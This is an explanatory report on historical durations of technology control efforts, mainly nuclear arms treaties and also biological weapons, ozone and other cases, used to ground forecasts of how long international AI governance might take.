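# How long it takes to bring a powerful technology under control: historical durations as a basis for forecasts

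## What is being timed and how past cases become a forecast

Governments have repeatedly tried to limit technologies they came to regard as dangerous, by negotiating treaties on nuclear arms, banning some weapons outright and agreeing to phase out chemicals that harm the environment. Scientists have at times halted their own research. Forecasters use the time these efforts took to estimate how long the next one will take, most of them with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. They draw their cases largely from diplomatic history and their methods from the psychology of judgement and, for difficult cases, medical statistics.

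Forecasters in this field want to know how long governments would take to bring a dangerous technology under control if they started today. Governments have reason to ask too. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting of Presidents Trump and Xi. People already use history to answer the question. The Financial Times opinion article *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* cites the early nuclear years as evidence that a stable peace can take decades.

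A technology is under control when agreed limits on it exist and the parties mostly keep them. Control comes in degrees. A treaty that stops more countries from acquiring a weapon achieves less control than one that takes the weapon away from everybody, so a duration means little without a stated degree of control.

### Stages, start dates and end dates

The path to control, and out of it again, runs through stages that a historian can more or less date.

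| Stage | Event that dates it |
|---|---|
| Recognition of the danger | A disaster, a test or a warning that governments take seriously |
| First proposal | Somebody with standing puts forward a plan for limits |
| Formal talks | Delegations meet with a mandate to negotiate |
| Signature | Governments sign an agreed text |
| Entry into force | The signed treaty becomes legally binding |
| Verified compliance | An independent body can check that the parties keep the agreement |
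| Decay | The limits lapse, or the parties or inspectors stop upholding them |
| Repair | The limits or the institution return to a stated level |

Eight stages make 28 pairs, so a single history contains up to 28 durations. In the nuclear case, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the United States presented a plan for international control to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the plan had failed by early 1947. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature on 1 July 1968, almost 23 years after Hiroshima, and entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to OECD-NEA's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Ten months (recognition to proposal), 23 years (recognition to signature) and 20 months (signature to legal force) are all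 correct, so a forecaster who picked one without saying which stages it runs between could defend almost any view.

When a treaty requires ratification, the time to signature measures how long governments took to show willingness, not how long they took to become bound. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains that signature does not yet bind a state to such a treaty. By signing, a government shows that it is willing to continue the process and takes on a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification binds the state, and the interval before it gives the government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws.

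Verification can prolong negotiations further or be left out of the agreement. The NPT includes it, with IAEA inspectors checking compliance, as described in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In the 1963 test-ban talks, a full ban needed inspectors on the ground because seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year while Washington was asking for seven. The two sides never resolved this or several other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that required intrusive inspection. The talks succeeded within months of that dispute if the endpoint is a signed treaty, but failed if it is a verified ban on all tests.

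Start dates are harder to establish than end dates. The signing of an agreement has a recorded date, but recognition of a danger spreads from a few specialists to a cabinet over years, and two careful historians may date it a decade apart. The first day of formal talks is a convenient starting point, but it leaves out the time it took to bring the delegations together. A forecaster who has data only on formal talks and wants to know when inspectors will be at work has to add time before and after the talks. Medical researchers time relapses and deaths, and *Survival Analysis Part I* sets out their rule for doing so, which is to state what the event is and when observation starts and finishes.

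### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would still take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, with most around two. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from a similar point. Fox replied that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated their own team slightly below average. The book took another eight years. Kahneman tells the story in *Beware the ‘inside view’*.

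Fox made two forecasts of the same project within minutes of each other. The first took the inside view, based on the particulars of the case, such as the chapters already written and the plan for the rest. The second took the outside view, based on the record of a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to serve as a guide. Kahneman regards the second forecast's accuracy as a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method. The story also leaves unclear when the seven years began. Kahneman asked about teams at the same point in the process, but he also writes that nobody wanted to invest "six more years", which fits a count from the project's beginning, a year earlier.

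Inside-view forecasts are often too short, and *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives a combinatorial reason. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no union strikes and bad weather doesn't delay the work. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one is substantial. The same is true of a treaty, which must go through five transitions between recognition of a danger and verified compliance. If each transition independently has a 90% chance of staying on schedule, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives another reason, which is that people tend to treat the problem before them as unique and so neglect the statistics of past cases.

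Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, attributes part of the forecasting error in transport planning to deliberate misstatement by people who want their project approved. Treaty forecasts are presumably distorted by both sides in a similar way, since campaigners have reason to promise a quick agreement and opponents have reason to call any agreement hopeless.

Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher who brought the outside view into the appraisal of roads and railways, credits its foundations to Kahneman and Tversky and to a later article by Dan Lovallo and Kahneman. The procedure, known as reference class forecasting, has three steps:

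1. Choose a reference class. It has to be broad enough to yield statistics and narrow enough for the comparison to mean something, and with treaties those two demands pull hard against each other.
2. Obtain the distribution of outcomes in the class. For durations, that means how many efforts took under two years, how many took over ten, and how many never reached the end date at all.
3. Place the new case in that distribution, and adjust for what sets it apart.

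The third step is where the inside view tends to creep back in, because a forecaster can always find reasons why this case is special. Kahneman and Tversky, whose original version had five steps, proposed a rule for the size of the adjustment. Start at the class average and move towards the intuitive estimate, but only by a fraction r, the correlation between such estimates and what later happened:

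corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If r is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

Few diplomats keep the record of past predictions needed to compute r. Kahneman and Tversky suggested a rough substitute, which is to estimate how often the forecaster could correctly say which of two cases will come out higher, double that share and subtract one. Suppose past agreements took five years on average, a diplomat's reading of the present talks suggests one year, and the diplomat could correctly pick the faster of two negotiations 65% of the time. Then r is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3, and the corrected forecast is 5 + 0.3 × (1 − 5) = 3.8 years. If the diplomat were right only half the time, r would be zero and the forecast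 would be the five-year average.

Knowledge of the case narrows the range of outcomes even less than it moves the average. Under standard assumptions the width of the range for a single case is the width for the class multiplied by √(1 − r²), which for an r of 0.3 comes to 95%. (One of those assumptions is a normal distribution. Durations cannot fall below zero and a few run very long, so for treaties the formula is at best a rough guide.)

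Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures. They also thought that some problems have little or no relevant record, such as predicting when medicine would find an effective cure for leukaemia. Predicting when a wholly new technology will be brought under control could well be another. One remedy they suggested is to change the quantity being forecast. Nobody can sensibly compare the costs of development projects in different industries, but their percentage overruns are comparable because they reflect how realistic planners are. A treaty forecaster could likewise estimate the factor by which negotiators usually overshoot their own deadlines and apply it to the current deadline. Flyvbjerg concedes that a forecast based on precedent may miss an outcome more extreme than any precedent, and changing the quantity does not remove that limit.

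### Unfinished cases and selection bias

The second step, obtaining the distribution, is easy to get wrong because some efforts are still going on when the forecaster looks. Statisticians call these unfinished cases right-censored. They had not succeeded when observation stopped, so only their minimum duration is known.

In an invented example, three of five negotiations ended in signature, after two, three and seven years, and the other two are still open after six and twelve years. Leaving out the open ones gives an average of (2 + 3 + 7) ÷ 3 = 4 years. Counting them as if they had ended today raises the average to 30 ÷ 5 = 6 years, which is still too low because both will run longer than they have so far. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a tutorial for medical researchers, warns against both shortcuts and recommends the Kaplan–Meier estimator instead.

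That method asks, at each signing, what share of the negotiations still under observation at that point came to an end:

- At year two, one of five signs, which leaves 80% unsigned.
- At year three, one of the remaining four signs, which leaves 60%.
- At year six, one open case leaves the count, because nobody has observed it any further. The share does not change.
- At year seven, one of the last two signs, which halves the share to 30%.

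The share of treaties still unsigned falls below half at year seven, so the median duration is seven years. The median for the three signed treaties alone is three years.

A cruder method uses the same information. The five negotiations lasted 30 years in total and produced three signatures, or one per ten years of talks. If that rate stays constant, the average negotiation lasts ten years. Estimates of the average therefore range from four years to ten, depending only on how the forecaster treats the two open cases. Five negotiations are too few to give a reliable figure, but the error is in the same direction in larger samples.

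Both methods assume that the open talks resemble the others and could still succeed. Counting collapsed talks as open wrongly treats them as if they could still succeed too. Fox's answer shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the 60% of teams that finished did so evenly between year seven and year ten. It would then have taken nine and a half years for half of all the teams, including those that quit, to finish. The whole group has no average time to completion, because two in five teams never finished.

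Selection bias is a related error that is harder to notice. It arises when cases enter a sample because of how they turned out. Suppose a researcher finds the invented negotiations in an archive of signed treaties. The two open ones are missing, so even a correct calculation gives four years. The Kaplan–Meier method does not fix this, because it can only correct for open cases that are in the sample. A real example is the data set in Simonelli (2011), *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, which covers the negotiations behind 168 multilateral agreements. It suits Simonelli's question of why some successful negotiations last longer than others. It cannot be used to estimate how long a government should expect to wait once talks begin, because it excludes talks that produced no agreement.

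The bias can also make forecasts too long, because a forecaster working from memory will probably recall a notorious deadlock before a dull convention that took only a year.

### Corruption, recovery and how long control lasts

Even once inspectors are at work, the institution that employs them can become corrupt. For these forecasts, corruption means broadly the capture or decay of an institution so that it no longer does the job its founders gave it. Bribery is one form, but an inspectorate is also corrupt if it defers to the firms it inspects, even if nobody is bribed, or if it has lost so many staff that it no longer carries out inspections.

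Recovery is the return of a corrupted institution to a stated level of performance, so the date of recovery depends on the level chosen. If an inspectorate once visited every site each year and then stopped, one analyst may date its recovery to the first new visit and another to the year it again reaches every site, which could be many years later.

Control can also end without anyone corrupting or capturing an institution. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no agreed successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). The NPT is harder to classify. It remains in force indefinitely, but its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus on an outcome document. Whether the NPT's control has started to decay, and in which year, depends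 on what the analyst measures.

A forecaster needs to know how long control lasts as well as how long it takes to build. Fearon's *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* models cooperation between states in these two phases. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then have to enforce it. Suppose a technology stays dangerous for 40 years. One agreement takes five years to build, holds for fifteen, breaks down, takes ten years to repair and then holds to the end, so it covers 25 of the 40 years. Another takes ten years to build and never fails, so it covers 30. Build time alone would favour the first agreement. The first might be better if most of the danger falls in the first decade, when it provides five years of cover and the second provides none, but build times are not enough to establish that.

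The time an agreement takes to negotiate is also related to how long it is expected to last. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, drew a random sample of agreements across issue areas and found that those without an expiry date took twice as long to bargain as those with one or with an otherwise short expected life. This makes sense because a government that expects to live with the terms permanently has more to gain by holding out. If a reference class contains many quickly negotiated treaties, the reason may be that they have expiry dates.

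When a technology advances quickly, the length of negotiations can also affect how long the resulting limits hold. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a ban, with verification, on research that leads towards AI far more capable than humans. They believe that their measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them now, but that advances in AI could make them less effective. Because the technology advances while delegates negotiate, the limits they finally sign may hold for less time than the same limits would have if adopted at the start of the talks.

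## Nuclear weapons: the most used case history

People debating AI regulation often refer to the early nuclear age. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich gives the example of Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, who told the US Senate in May 2023 that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology. The case appeals to forecasters partly because it has an unusually clear starting point. The whole world learned of the atomic bomb in the days after the United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The table counts the years from that day.

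| Date | Step | Years since Hiroshima | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1946 | Acheson–Lilienthal report | 0.6 | None (a proposal for international ownership) |
| 14 June 1946 | Baruch Plan goes to the UN | 0.9 | None (a proposal that failed within months) |
| July 1957 | IAEA begins | 12.0 | Inspection where governments agree to it |
| 5 August 1963 | Partial test ban, signature | 18.0 | No tests in the air, in space or under water |
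| 1 July 1968 | NPT, signature | 22.9 | None yet binding |
| 5 March 1970 | NPT, entry into force | 24.6 | Members without the bomb may not acquire it |
| 26 May 1972 | SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks), signature | 26.8 | A freeze on US and Soviet missile launchers |
| 8 December 1987 | INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Treaty, signature | 42.3 | Abolition of one class of missile, with inspectors on site |
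| 31 July 1991 | START I (Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty), signature | 46.0 | Verified cuts in long-range weapons |
| 24 September 1996 | Comprehensive test ban opens for signature | 51.1 | A ban on all nuclear tests, still not in force |
| 8 April 2010 | New START, signature | 64.7 | Lower verified limits on long-range weapons |
| 5 February 2026 | New START expires | 80.5 | No binding limits on US and Russian arsenals |

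The 1946 plan would have removed the bomb from every national arsenal. The later treaties in the table, even taken together, do not go that far. Stockpiles grew from under 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the 1946 plan for lessons about technologies such as AI.

### Why the 1946 plan failed

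People proposed international control before anyone had tested a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill in May 1944, and Franklin Roosevelt that August, to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks. (A clock that starts at the first proposal therefore starts fifteen months before Hiroshima, when hardly anyone outside the project knew that there was anything to control.)

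The most detailed American scheme was the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and a few other consultants wrote for the State Department. They concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. Under their scheme a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and run every plant with a military use, while governments kept their power stations. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the system broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process. The scheme also depended on Oppenheimer's belief that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel by adding an isotope that made it useless in a bomb, which would have let inspectors clearly distinguish civilian from military material. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, correctly,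 as impractical.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to take the scheme to the UN, and Baruch rewrote it. His version would have returned mining and refining to private companies, threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and abolished the Security Council veto in atomic matters. Five days after he presented it, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko answered with a plan to ban the bomb outright. In December ten countries voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which had the effect of a veto.

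Zaidi and Dafoe judge that there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. One was the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet atomic resources, while the United States would give up its bombs last and could keep making them for most of the process. Once the survey was complete, Washington could have withdrawn with all its weapons and detailed knowledge of the Soviet programme. Henry Wallace, then US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game.

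Gromyko's plan reversed the order. It required all bombs to be destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect and left each country to punish its own violators. The United States would have disarmed with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not secretly building a bomb. Compromise is hard when one side has weapons and the other has only secrets, because whichever side gives up its advantage first has little left to bargain with.

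Inspection posed another problem, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have since analysed in general terms. Inspectors who see enough to rule out a secret weapons programme also see enough to tell their own air force where to strike. The Soviet Union had reason to fear such a strike. Several American generals favoured destroying the Soviet programme before it produced a bomb, and according to someone in the audience, the philosopher Bertrand Russell supported this in a speech. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have satisfied the United States without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

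Secrecy distorted Americans' judgement of how much they could gain from a deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme, controlled most of the relevant information and usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who administered American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules stifled their warning. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Officials who believed the lead would last decades saw little urgency in giving it up, and few knew how small it was. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs, counting reserves, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

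Stalin had his own reasons to refuse. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb, and Baruch's plan would have required him to stop while the Americans still had theirs. The Soviets also didn't regard the UN as neutral, since the United States and its allies dominated it. A physicist who advised the Soviet delegation expected any control agency to be "in reality, probably… American". That explains why the Soviet side insisted on keeping the veto. Critics such as Dean Acheson, whose name was on the original report, thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto, because a country that broke the agreement would face either war or no consequences, whatever the UN's voting rules.

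Domestic politics made this worse. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and made the veto a public cause, which made it hard for him to back down. Meanwhile, Congress was arguing over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy inside the United States. The quarrel hardened party lines on international control and took up the time of the scientists who had been its main advocates. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 then greatly reduced public support for international control. Public opinion had been confused from the start. Surveys in September 1945 found that about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long.

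By mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost any hope it had for the plan and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, and the Soviets had similar motives. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-run talks would have changed the result. They think success would have required something much larger, such as military parity between the two powers, or Stalin's death in 1945 and a successor willing to accept second place. Their evidence is stronger for Washington than for Moscow, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, the talks did not fail for lack of time, and the months from June to December 1946 don't show how long two willing governments need to bargain. A forecaster should record 1946 as a failed attempt, not as the start of a negotiation that succeeded in 1968.

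### What had changed by 1968

The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly, and by the 1960s each superpower could devastate the other. This removed much of the old quarrel about who should disarm first and made limits easier to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country is sure it can strike back after any attack. A government that accepts a limit after that point gives up less than Stalin or Truman would have.

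The United States and the Soviet Union also faced a common problem as other countries acquired nuclear weapons. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study that named eight likely candidates, among them Sweden, Australia and Japan. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that Washington and Moscow responded with a tacit partnership to limit the spread. Negotiations began in earnest in Geneva in 1965 and produced the NPT three years later.

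The NPT also demanded far less than the Baruch Plan. Countries that had already tested a weapon promised not to pass it on, and the other members promised not to acquire one. The superpowers kept their arsenals and promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, with no deadline. Only countries without the bomb had to accept inspections under the treaty, so Moscow did not have to open its weapons plants to foreigners. The hardest problems of 1946 had either eased or were left out of the treaty.

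Robichaud argues in Asterisk that the treaty was "more signal than barrier" in its early years. France and China stayed out, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, and inspectors saw only what governments chose to declare. Governments tightened the system after shocks. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the exporting countries drew up common rules on which nuclear goods they would sell only under IAEA inspection. In the 1990s inspectors found that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in the 140 states that have accepted it.

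Formal talks took up about three of the 23 years between Hiroshima and the signing of the NPT. For much of the rest, the two superpowers were still becoming vulnerable and starting to worry about third countries. Applying the 23 years to another technology therefore assumes that rival governments will take about as long to reach a similar position. They could get there within months if a dangerous capability spreads quickly, or never if one side stays far ahead. This explanation of the delay is inferred from a single sequence of events, and other causes are hard to exclude. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both governments and may have mattered as much as either of the slower changes.

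### Limits on arsenals and tests

The superpowers accepted limits on their own long-range weapons in 1972. SALT I combined a five-year freeze on missile launchers with a treaty restricting missile defences. Each side could check the other's silos by satellite, so they avoided the argument over on-site inspectors. They agreed to on-site inspections in the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. This was 42 years after Hiroshima, and neither side could have tolerated such access in 1946. START I extended on-site inspection to long-range weapons in 1991.

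New START, the last agreement in this line, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), the treaty was signed in April 2010, entered into force on 5 February 2011, received its only permitted extension in February 2021, was suspended by Russia in February 2023 and expired on 5 February 2026.

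In September 2025, Moscow had offered to keep to New START's main limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not respond before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Two days before the treaty expired, Rose Gottemoeller, its chief American negotiator, warned senators that if Washington ignored the offer, Russia could quickly get ahead in loading extra warheads onto its missiles. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports her testimony.

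New START's expiry ended a series of agreements that stretched back more than half a century, according to *New START nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* (Faulconbridge and Trevelyan, 2026). Almost 54 years passed between the signing of SALT I and the end of New START, twice the 27 years between Hiroshima and SALT I. Treaties did not cover every one of those 54 years, and the date when control ended is debatable. New START lasted fifteen years if counted to its expiry, but twelve if counted to Russia's suspension. The shorter figure is the better measure of verified compliance, because outsiders had much less information during the last three years. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

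Nobody has yet begun to negotiate a replacement. In November 2026 Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen with the stated goal of denuclearisation (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). They promised dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable and no mention of talks on reductions (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China refuses three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). The obstacle is similar to the one in 1946, since a country that is behind has reason to fear that an agreement will keep it there.

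The comprehensive test ban has a different problem. It takes effect only after 44 named countries with nuclear reactors have all ratified it (Reaching Critical Will, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*). Nine were still missing in 2026, including the United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia, which had ratified it in 2000, withdrew its ratification in November 2023, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation records. Russia's withdrawal left 35 of the 44 required ratifications, down from 36.

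Thirty years after it opened for signature, the nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force, but 178 states have ratified it, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its preparatory commission has spent two decades building a system that can detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since the treaty opened for signature. In practice, governments have had a good deal of control over testing for most of those thirty years, with working verification but no binding treaty.

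### One year, a quarter of a century, or never

If the count starts at Hiroshima, estimates of how long it takes to bring nuclear weapons under control can range from ten months to more than eighty years, depending on the end date. Writers choose different end dates to suit different arguments.

The United States, as the leading power, took ten months to make a formal offer. The Financial Times article contrasts this with the decades that a stable peace can take, and uses both durations to argue that governments should start negotiating about military AI now, even though China and Russia will probably refuse in the short run. The ten months are a weak precedent for speed, because the other side rejected the proposal and the American government itself soon stopped believing in it.

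Röhrlich stops the clock at the first international nuclear authority, the IAEA, and gets "over a decade". She is arguing against simple analogies, and her point about the agency is that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on and not the most foolproof ones. Her duration also depends on the start date. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and from there it took less than four years. (Forecasters have since treated the IAEA's safeguards agreements with individual countries as a reference class in their own right.)

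The quarter of a century is the time from Hiroshima to the NPT's entry into force, 24 years and seven months later. It is the natural figure for how long a binding, near-global treaty took, but it is too short for how long it took to give inspectors adequate powers to find a hidden programme. They lacked those powers until the Additional Protocol of 1997, almost 52 years after Hiroshima.

Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, says that a stronger and more universal nuclear regime took three decades, and concludes that people who want to regulate AI should not despair if the first rules are weak. He names India's test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991 as shocks that helped bring the change about. The discovery in Iraq came 46 years after Hiroshima, but both events fall within three decades of the NPT's signing in 1968. On that reading, three decades is how long a weak treaty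 took to become a strong one, and the time from the bomb's invention is about twenty years longer.

The bomb has not been removed from all national arsenals, which was the Baruch Plan's goal, so by that measure the time to control is "not yet, after 81 years" rather than "never". Trump expressed the pessimistic view in Shenzhen when he said of nuclear weapons that it was not easy to "give them up". Supporters of abolition see the case differently. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 2017, outlaws the bomb for its members, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* points out that its membership has lately grown much as that of the NPT and the ban on biological weapons did at the same age. The comparison is fair as a count of members, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

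### What a single case can show

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years are to some extent a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore put less weight on the outcome than on how officials formed beliefs, reacted to information and chose strategies. This approach suggests questions to ask about any new negotiation, such as whether one side has to reveal its secrets before the other gives anything up, whether inspectors would learn enough to help an attacker, and whether leaders know how large their lead is. The answers matter whether or not AI resembles nuclear weapons in other respects, which is disputed.

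A single case can also prove that something is possible. Two hostile superpowers let inspectors onto each other's missile bases, and governments went from serious talks to a signed global treaty in about three years. But one case is almost useless for estimating how often such things happen.

If efforts to reach a treaty like the NPT succeed at a constant rate, and the only evidence is one success after 24.6 years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average wait runs from 6.7 years to about 970. With a true average of 6.7 years, one effort in forty would take at least 24.6 years, and with an average of about 970, one in forty would succeed at least that fast. Even 81 years without abolition are weaker evidence than they seem. If the chance of success were 3.7% each year, half of such efforts would succeed within 19 years, but one in twenty would still be unfinished after 81. The constant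 rate is itself a generous assumption, given how much conditions changed between 1946 and 1968.

Splitting the history into separate treaties gives more data points, and researchers have counted verified arms control agreements by decade. But these data points are not independent. The same two governments negotiated most of the treaties that limited arsenals, and New START's negotiators could borrow from START I. A set of treaties from one rivalry therefore provides much less information than the same number of treaties from separate rivalries.

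Forecasters in the nuclear age also generalized too readily from small samples. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, observed that no country had so far resisted making a bomb once it was physically able to, an outside view based on a handful of countries. A survey by the scholar Moeed Yusuf, which Robichaud cites in Asterisk, found that the overwhelming majority of studies between 1949 and 1964 treated further spread as inevitable. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, well short of the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared would have them by the 1970s.

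## Case histories of other technologies

Treaties from a single rivalry give a forecaster little evidence, so the six cases below cover technologies with different makers and users. They are not fully independent of the nuclear case, since the United States and the Soviet Union also settled the text of the biological weapons treaty. But biologists, chemical companies and airlines had their own motives. The binding-rule column gives the date the main rule took effect.

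| Case | Danger recognised | First international or professional step | Binding rule | Verified compliance | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | By 1925 | June 1925: Geneva Protocol bans use in war | 26 March 1975: Biological Weapons Convention | None | 189 members, no inspectors |
| Chemical weapons | April 1915: gas attack at Ypres | June 1925: Geneva Protocol bans use in war | 29 April 1997: Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors since 1997 | 193 members; declared stocks gone since 2023; some violations |
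| Ozone-depleting chemicals | June 1974: scientists predict ozone loss | March 1977: UN plan for joint research | 1 January 1989: Montreal Protocol | Partial: national reports, plus independent measurements of the air | Almost all production ended; ozone layer slowly recovering |
| Recombinant DNA | June 1973: biologists raise the alarm | July 1974: call for a pause | June 1976: US guidelines, for federally funded laboratories | None independent; each institution has its own committee | Guidelines still apply, in a much looser form |
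| Cluster munitions | 1960s | 1970s: proposals for a ban fail | 1 August 2010: Convention on Cluster Munitions | None; members report on themselves | 112 members; United States, Russia and China outside |
| Civil aviation | 1908: foreign balloons land in France | May 1910: Paris conference, no agreement | July 1922: Paris Convention | Audits since 1999 | 193 members of the successor treaty |

Recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, went from recognition of the problem to a binding rule in three years. Ozone-depleting chemicals and aviation took about 14 years each, cluster munitions more than 40, biological weapons 50 and chemical weapons 82. The talks that finally succeeded were usually much shorter, taking nine months for the Montreal Protocol on ozone, under two years for cluster munitions and about three for biological weapons. As with the NPT, most of the time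 passed before governments negotiated seriously.

Governments had already banned gas shells at The Hague in 1899, so a historian could add sixteen years to the chemical case.

Aviation differs from the other cases because governments wanted more of it. After German balloons repeatedly came down in France, the French government invited other European states to Paris in 1910 to agree on rules. They failed to agree on a treaty because they were split over whether a country could close its airspace to foreigners. After the First World War, every government wanted the right to keep foreign aircraft out, and in 1919 delegates wrote a convention within months. The UN's civil aviation agency did not begin mandatory independent audits of national safety oversight until 1999, some 90 years after the balloon landings.

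### Biological weapons: a quick treaty without inspectors

Several governments joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on condition that they could still retaliate in kind, which reduced it to a promise not to use the weapons first. After the Second World War, diplomats discussed biological and chemical weapons together and made no progress for many years. In 1968 Britain proposed separating the two and dealing with biological weapons first. According to UNODA, talks ran in Geneva from 1969 until September 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972. Tuzmukhamedov records that the UN General Assembly had already endorsed the text by 110 votes to none, with one abstention.

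Two things made this speed possible. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks soon afterwards, so it was giving up nothing it still wanted. The joint US–Soviet text also dropped the hardest parts of the British draft, which were a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

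At the end of 1971, after the text of the Biological Weapons Convention was completed but before it was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Its scientists used the new field of molecular genetics to try to make germs hardier, more virulent and resistant to antibiotics. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven factories kept ready for wartime production. Together, these factories could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Biopreparat, the programme's civilian front organisation, employed more than 50,000 people, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

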